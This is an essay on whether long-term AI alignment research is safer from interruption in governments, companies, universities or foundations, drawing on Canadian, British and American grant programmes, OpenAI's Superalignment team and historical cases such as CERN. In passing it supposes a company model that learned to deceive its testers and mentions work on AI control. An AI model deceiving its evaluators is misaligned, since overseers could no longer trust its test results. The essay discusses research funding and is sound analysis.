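Canada put an independent organisation between its ministers and some of its AI safety researchers. The government founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and divided its research into two parts, as Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reported. The government directs one part itself and funds the other through an agreement with CIFAR, a research charity that also receives money from Alberta, Québec, foundations and companies.

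CIFAR's programme has C$27 million of federal money, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). CIFAR said a scientific committee would guide the work, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes. A new minister who disliked a project would have to pressure CIFAR or change the government's agreement with it, which is harder than instructing a civil servant and more likely to attract notice.

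The grants themselves last no longer than the British ones. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, described ten projects that each received C$100,000 for one year. In February 2026 CIFAR added four projects under the Alignment Project. In one of them, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying how to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that each of the four gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year.

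One year of these four grants costs C$660,000. Canada pledged C$1 million (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*), which at the same rate would leave enough to extend only two of them by a year. CIFAR could add money from the rest of its programme. It awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

Canada has the better organisation for continuity, while Britain's coalition draws on more varied funding. CIFAR would probably outlast a change of minister, and it has experience of supporting researchers over many years. But Lowey reported that its safety programme would focus at first on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity. CIFAR could therefore protect alignment research well, but only if it chose to support it. Neither country has promised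 any group enough money for a four-year programme.

### The American grant terminations of 2025

Outside researchers can lose their funding when a government opposes their subjects, as has happened in the United States. In June 2025, staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote in an open letter that the agency had terminated 2,100 research grants, worth about $9.5 billion, since Donald Trump took office. The National Science Foundation had ended more than 1,500 by then. Many of the terminated grants concerned diversity, the health of minorities or misinformation, and others were held by universities in dispute with the administration.

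Most of these researchers had done nothing wrong. The agencies relied mainly on a federal rule that allows them to end a grant if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The rule covers terminations under the terms of a grant, so the wording of those terms matters. Lawyers disagreed about whether "priorities" meant the agency's priorities when it made the award or those of a new administration. Under the second reading, an agency could end any grant after an election if the new administration had different priorities.

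In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that the NIH grant terminations challenged in two lawsuits were illegal because the agency had not given reasoned explanations for them. NIH began to restore about 900 grants. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the part of his judgment that covered the grants. The majority thought researchers who wanted their grants back probably had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. That court can award money, but it usually cannot order an agency to restart a project.

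Researchers had more success with constitutional arguments. In September another judge in Boston ruled that the administration had unlawfully cut off about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard, partly in retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. The administration appealed. An alignment group that lost its grant because of a new minister's priorities would struggle to make the same argument.

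The American grants were still harder to end than DSIT's. NIH had to give a reason, which researchers could challenge, whereas DSIT does not need one. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to rewrite their grant terms so that they too could end awards "for convenience", without giving a reason.

The terminations also revealed a weakness in paying for several years of research upfront. An agency can set aside the whole sum at the start, but universities normally draw the money as they spend it, and a termination stops them from drawing the rest. Even money that has left the agency may not be safe. In 2025 the administration had $20 billion of climate grants frozen after the Environmental Protection Agency had already moved the money to accounts at Citibank, and the recipients were still in court at the end of the year. A university is in a much stronger position once the cash is in its own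 account.

### Framingham, Mauna Loa and CERN

Some publicly funded research has lasted far longer than any government. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948. American health officials recruited 5,209 adults from a town in Massachusetts and examined them every two years to find out who developed heart disease. By the 1960s the study had shown that high blood pressure, high cholesterol and smoking raised the risk. The government had planned for the study to run about 20 years and decided to end its support around 1970.

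Thomas Dawber, a former director of the study who had moved to Boston University, raised private money to keep it going. Donors reportedly included a tobacco industry body, even though the study had linked smoking to heart disease. Federal money soon returned through a contract with the university, and in 1971 the researchers began recruiting the participants' children. In 2013, automatic budget cuts took about $4 million from the study's $9 million yearly contract.

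The Framingham Heart Study survived its crisis because a university could take it over and because its results were already famous after two decades of publications. A four-year alignment programme that loses its funding in the second year would have much less to show a donor, which is one more reason to split the work into stages that each produce results.

The carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, started with less support. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began the measurements in 1958. In early 1964 budget cuts left him without enough staff to run the instruments, so the record has no values for February, March and April. Officials also questioned more than once whether taking the same measurement year after year was research.

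In 1974 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal weather and ocean agency, began its own measurements at the same site, so the record no longer depends on a single organisation. The agency's measurements are still exposed to politics. The White House budget proposal for fiscal 2026 would have closed the research office responsible for the observatory, but Congress kept the office open.

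Keeling's gap did little scientific harm, because carbon dioxide levels follow a regular yearly pattern and he could estimate the missing months. A gap does more harm to alignment research if the team disperses. Alignment researchers could more easily copy the use of a second set of instruments. If two groups in different countries maintained the same test of honesty in AI systems, they could check each other's results, and either could continue the test if the other stopped.

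CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the strongest protection of the three. Its founding treaty came into force in 1954 with 12 member states, and it now has 25. Each pays a share based mainly on its national income, and no country must pay more than a quarter of the budget. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. The treaty also bars military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available, so no single minister can order it to keep a finding secret.

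CERN's treaty did not allow members to leave for the first seven years. A country can now withdraw by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of a financial year. Because the notice period is quite short, it does less to keep members in than the losses that come with leaving. A country that leaves gives up its vote on what to build, and its physicists and companies lose some access to the laboratory. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Austria's science minister announced a withdrawal in May 2009, but the chancellor reversed the decision within days.

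Shared funding also means that one government's financial troubles rarely end a project. In 1996, while CERN was preparing to build the Large Hadron Collider, Germany pressed for lower payments and the members cut the budget. CERN borrowed money and built the accelerator anyway. The American supercollider, by contrast, depended on a single legislature, which cancelled it in 1993.

CERN would be hard to copy quickly. Its treaty took effect almost three years after governments held their first conference on the laboratory in December 1951, even though physicists already agreed that they needed an accelerator too expensive for one country. Alignment researchers do not agree that they need one large machine, and a single university could afford most of their projects. A treaty might be worth the trouble for a shared computing centre, but grants could start much sooner.

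### What an alignment programme can copy now

Having several funders makes a project much less likely to lose all its money. Suppose, for illustration, that three funders each pay a third of a project's costs and each has a 20% chance of withdrawing before the end. The chance that at least one withdraws is 49%, compared with 20% for a project with one funder. But the chance that all three withdraw is only 0.8%, and the project has a 90% chance of keeping at least two thirds of its money. The benefit depends on the group being able to work with less money and on the funders deciding independently. A scandal involving one AI company, for example, might lead several of them to withdraw at once.

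The Alignment Project could provide this protection by giving some groups two funders each. UK AISI allows co-funding if applicants declare it. The department could give up its right to refuse matching money, or promise to refuse it only when a donor has a clear conflict of interest.

The partners could also split the costs according to what each can promise. British departments struggle to pay years in advance, but a foundation can transfer the whole sum at the start. The foundation could cover salaries for the full four years, while the government paid for computing and travel, which a group can cut more easily if a minister stops the payments.

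Overlapping grants would give researchers more warning of a funding cut. A group that needs £250,000 a year could hold two grants of £125,000 a year, each lasting two years, with the second starting a year after the first. If the funders stopped renewing them, the group would lose half its money first and the other half a year later. It would have time to finish experiments, and its doctoral students could look for other support. The Alignment Project announced its first 60 awards together. A project that began then and ran for the recommended maximum of two years would end in early 2028, so grants will overlap only if there is another round before then.

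Better notice terms would cost little and need no new law. The department shortened the notice period with one line in a covering letter, and could lengthen it to a year in the same way. It could also agree to pay the salaries of people already hired until their contracts end. A future minister could still cancel the grants, but would have less reason to, because it would save less money.

The last step is to publish as the work goes along. UK AISI's agreement lets researchers spend grant money on publishing their results, but UK AISI told applicants it would decide any publication restrictions case by case. A written right to publish, with a short delay for dangerous details, would be safer. Every group has to send UK AISI a final report on its findings. If UK AISI put these reports online, including the approaches that failed, other researchers could avoid repeating those failures. Open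 code and test data would also help, provided somebody has the money to maintain them.

### Research that has to stay close to governments or companies

Grants work best for research that a university can do with its own people and publicly available models. Bergemann and Morris can study incentives without seeing a secret model, and Jiang can develop her statistical methods on open ones. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it argued that outside teams were useful for ideas that might not fit any one company's plans.

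It also said that AI developers were uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. Even with more funders and longer contracts, a university cannot find out how a company's unreleased model learned to deceive its testers unless the company shares the model and probably some details of its training. The Stanford group can test its training method on moderately large models, but somebody would have to repeat the tests at a company's scale before using the method on the most capable systems.

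UK AISI can also combine secret government information, such as intelligence about attacks on AI laboratories, with its access to company models, which a group at a foreign university usually cannot do. A government that moved all its alignment research outside would protect the theory but make it harder to test on the systems that matter most. It would also need to keep a few alignment experts, if only to advise the outside groups and understand their results.

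### The politics of foreign partners

Partners in other countries make a programme less dependent on any one government, but they expose it to the decisions of several. In 2026 the US government reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model, though it is unclear whether the request was the reason. Either way, a British alignment programme that relied on early access to American models could lose that access through a decision made without any British minister.

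Many of the Alignment Project's partners are American, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, which provides cloud computing. A US administration could discourage them from taking part without touching the British budget. In a milder example from May 2025, NIH stopped making new awards that passed money to foreign partners until it had a new system for tracking the payments. The pause delayed researchers abroad regardless of the quality of their work.

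After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's members decided not to renew their cooperation agreement with Russia. Its expiry in November 2024 affected about 500 scientists, but the laboratory carried on because no experiment depended entirely on Russian money or equipment. An alignment programme could check whether any of its work depends entirely on one partner, and keep a second source of computing or an open model ready wherever losing that partner would stop the work.

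## Whether companies, universities and foundations are steadier

Political turnover is a good reason to keep long-term alignment research out of government only if the research would be safer from interruption somewhere else. Companies, universities and foundations have no elections, but their managers and donors can interrupt a programme too. Useful points of comparison with government are who can interrupt a programme, how fast they can do it, how often it has happened and what is left afterwards.

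### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was aligned, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

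The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing six unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

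The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the 20% was a yearly figure or a total to spread over four years. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by 2026. OpenAI also reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so a four-year programme would have faced about 16 reviews, compared with four yearly votes in Congress.

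It is unclear how much commercial pressure contributed to the shortage of chips. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever was apparently the only member with enough influence to argue for a larger share, so the team depended heavily on him. After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied more on testing models in development than on theory about future ones. If a minister made the same shift at a government institute, it would amount to changing the institute's remit.

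Some of the research continued at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that, according to the company, its research teams would absorb the work. OpenAI later had an Alignment team again. In *Announcing*, a post about the launch of OpenAI's alignment blog, a member of that team recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected. The blog's first post, *Hello World*, lists keeping self-improving AI controllable among OpenAI's research aims.

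Other researchers took their ideas elsewhere. Fortune (2024) named Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns among those who had left by August 2024. Kirchner went to Anthropic and co-wrote its August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, which are close to what Superalignment had set out to build. But people who leave a company can't take its unpublished results, code or chips, so they have to redo some of the work.

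### Later changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work at least three more times since then. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised it on how prepared the world was for more capable AI, according to Quartz. Early in 2026 it also broke up its mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created this team of seven to promote the company's mission. Despite its name, the team is therefore a poor example of an alignment research team.

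The next change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems and the safety teams began reporting to an executive in charge of both research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI made four such changes in 26 months, almost twice the rate at which Britain has changed the minister responsible for UK AISI, though not all four affected alignment research.

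Companies can evidently disrupt evaluation teams too. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but in both accounts senior staff divide responsibility for biological and cyber risks between them. Aleksander Madry, who first led the team, moved to other work in mid-2024, left the company in May 2026 and returned in October to work on safety, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

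In October 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Balesni believed it had fired them for putting safety before its corporate interests. Korbak had led UK AISI's January 2025 work on a safety case for AI control before joining OpenAI. His move from government to a company did not give him a secure place to do research.

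### Company teams that have lasted

Google DeepMind is the best counterexample. It was publishing alignment research by 2017. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes a team with groups for scalable oversight and interpretability, which was still the company's main team for this research in July 2026. Google DeepMind researchers also helped develop the 2025 and 2026 debate protocols, so the company has supported at least one long line of theoretical work.

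The team's priorities have still changed. Its leaders wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) that they now "focus more on landing things in production". Rohin Shah had told the podcaster Wiblin in December 2025 that deciding what safety work to do was less of a challenge than implementing it within an AI company's competing constraints. A team can lose a long-term project this way even if the company keeps the team open. Two of its researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced in September 2026 that they had left. They were worried about the pace of AI development, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), and neither complained that the company had cancelled his research.

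Anthropic has also supported interpretability since it was founded in 2021. The research began with very small models, and by 2025 the team could trace some of the steps by which a commercial model reached an answer. The work produced publishable findings every year or so, which probably made it easier to defend inside a company than a theory that is useful only once it is complete.

### Universities

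A professor with American-style tenure can keep their job until retirement unless the university has a serious reason to dismiss them or runs into severe financial trouble. No minister or company manager can order such a professor to change research subject. Britain ended this form of tenure for new appointments in the late 1980s, though many academics there still have permanent contracts.

Tenure protects a professor's salary, but not the funding for the rest of the group. Outside grants usually pay for doctoral students, junior researchers and computers, and governments can terminate the grants they fund, as the United States did in 2025. A professor who loses a grant can still work alone on a proof, but probably can't run a large experiment.

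A doctorate usually takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain, which is long enough for a substantial project. Shah began his in 2014 and finished in 2020, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. In his fourth year he joined CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, to work on systems that can help people without being given their goals in advance. He then moved to DeepMind. A university programme loses its most experienced students every year as they graduate, so it needs a professor or permanent researcher to keep it going.

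Universities can also close their research centres. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and studied large risks to humanity, including AI. According to the institute, the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. It closed in April 2024. It had lasted longer than any company's alignment team, but because of the freeze it could not replace departing staff for its last four years.

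### Foundations

A foundation can promise money for years and pay it in advance, but the promise depends on the donor's finances. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By September it had committed about $160 million. In November FTX could not repay its customers. The fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

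After FTX collapsed, many grantees never received the payments they were waiting for, and lawyers for FTX's creditors could try to recover money already paid to others. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to pay back about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The lawyers also investigated payments of $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety. A government that cancels a grant normally stops only future payments, but FTX's collapse also put at risk money that some grantees had already spent.

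The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work, decided to return the $1.25 million it had received. Paul Christiano had run it since March 2021, after four years on OpenAI's safety team, according to his *AI alignment*. The centre had other money and kept operating, even after he left for the American government in 2024.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. But it also paused most of its new commitments in the same field while it worked out how much it could still spend there, so it was being cautious just when grantees most needed a second funder.

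CHAI has had much steadier support. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it about $5.6 million over five years when it opened in 2016, and about $11.4 million over another five years in 2021. The two grants spanned about a decade, during which CHAI kept working on machines that are uncertain about what people want. But Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who can change their minds without consulting anyone. In 2024 their foundation withdrew from several subjects, though not from AI safety.

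### The record so far

The table orders the cases by time from launch to interruption, and then lists the programmes with no known interruption. It includes two British government cases for comparison.

| Programme | Main work | Started | Interrupted | Time | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | Grants, some for alignment | February 2022 | November 2022 | 8 months | Grantees who had or found other money |
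| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Alignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Published papers; staff at OpenAI and its rivals |
| UK AISI's work on bias | Mainly evaluation | November 2023 | February 2025 | 15 months | The institute and its other research |
| OpenAI's mission alignment team | Promoting the company's mission | September 2024 | By February 2026 | About 16 months | The staff, in other teams |
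| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Evaluation | October 2023 | July 2026 (OpenAI disputes this) | 33 months | The work, divided by subject |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Large risks, including AI | 2005 | 2020 (hiring freeze), closed 2024 | About 15 years | Publications; staff who moved elsewhere |
| UK AISI's alignment team | Alignment | By May 2025 | None known, though some staff left in 2026 | About 19 months so far | – |
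| Anthropic's interpretability team | Alignment | 2021 | None known | About 5 years so far | – |
| Google DeepMind's alignment research | Alignment | By 2017 | None known | About 9 years so far | – |
| CHAI, Berkeley | Alignment | 2016 | None known | About 10 years so far | – |

The table can show what is possible in each kind of organisation, but not how likely it is, because the cases are few and journalists write far more about a team that collapses than about one that keeps working. Suppose 10 out of 100 programmes fail early, and the press covers all 10 failures but only 10 of the 90 survivors. A reader would think half of all programmes fail, when only 10% do. The table may also miss failures that nobody announced, such as a project that slowly lost its chips.

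### Should government leave long research to others?

Research has not always been steadier outside government, though some people assume it is when they argue that government institutes should keep to short evaluations and leave long alignment research to others. They point out that evaluations fit more easily between changes of minister, and that companies have more money, more chips and the most capable models. CHAI and Google DeepMind have both kept going for longer than any government AI institute has existed, but OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund each ended sooner after launch than UK AISI's work on bias. In 2023, a researcher comparing promises would have had good reason to choose OpenAI, which offered a four-year goal and a fifth of its computing power.

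The argument also assumes that others will do the research that governments need. Companies have a strong interest in methods that make their next product behave well, but less interest in showing that no existing method would make a much more capable system safe. They can also decide which findings outsiders see. University researchers are freer to choose such questions but usually can't study unreleased models. If a government wanted to rely on others, it would have to fund universities for several years at a time and get companies to give university researchers access to those models, and both depend on political decisions.

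Others conclude the opposite, that government should do long research because commercial pressure interrupts it too. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described OpenAI and its competitors as racing to build more capable systems, which gives managers a reason to move chips and people away from research with distant benefits. But commercial pressure explains only some of the cases in the table. Fraud destroyed the FTX Future Fund, and a university faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring. Google DeepMind and Anthropic face much the same competition as OpenAI but have kept alignment teams for years.

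Government would not necessarily be steadier even if commercial pressure always interrupted research. UK AISI's alignment team is less than two years old, counting from its published agenda, and the American centre has no comparable team. Private-sector failures show at most that moving research out of government exchanges one set of risks for another.

A better reason for governments to do some of this research is that their programmes tend to fail at different times and for different reasons from private ones. A company team and a government team working on the same problem therefore provide much the same protection as several funders for one project. The protection is weaker if the teams share funders or depend on the same company's models. The second team also helps only if it can see the first one's results.

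When a programme ends, its researchers also need somewhere to continue their work. Research on debate began at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving took it to DeepMind and then to UK AISI. Some of UK AISI's alignment researchers have since moved to the non-profit Resolution. If governments withdrew from long-term alignment research, a team that lost its place at a company would have fewer options for continuing its work.
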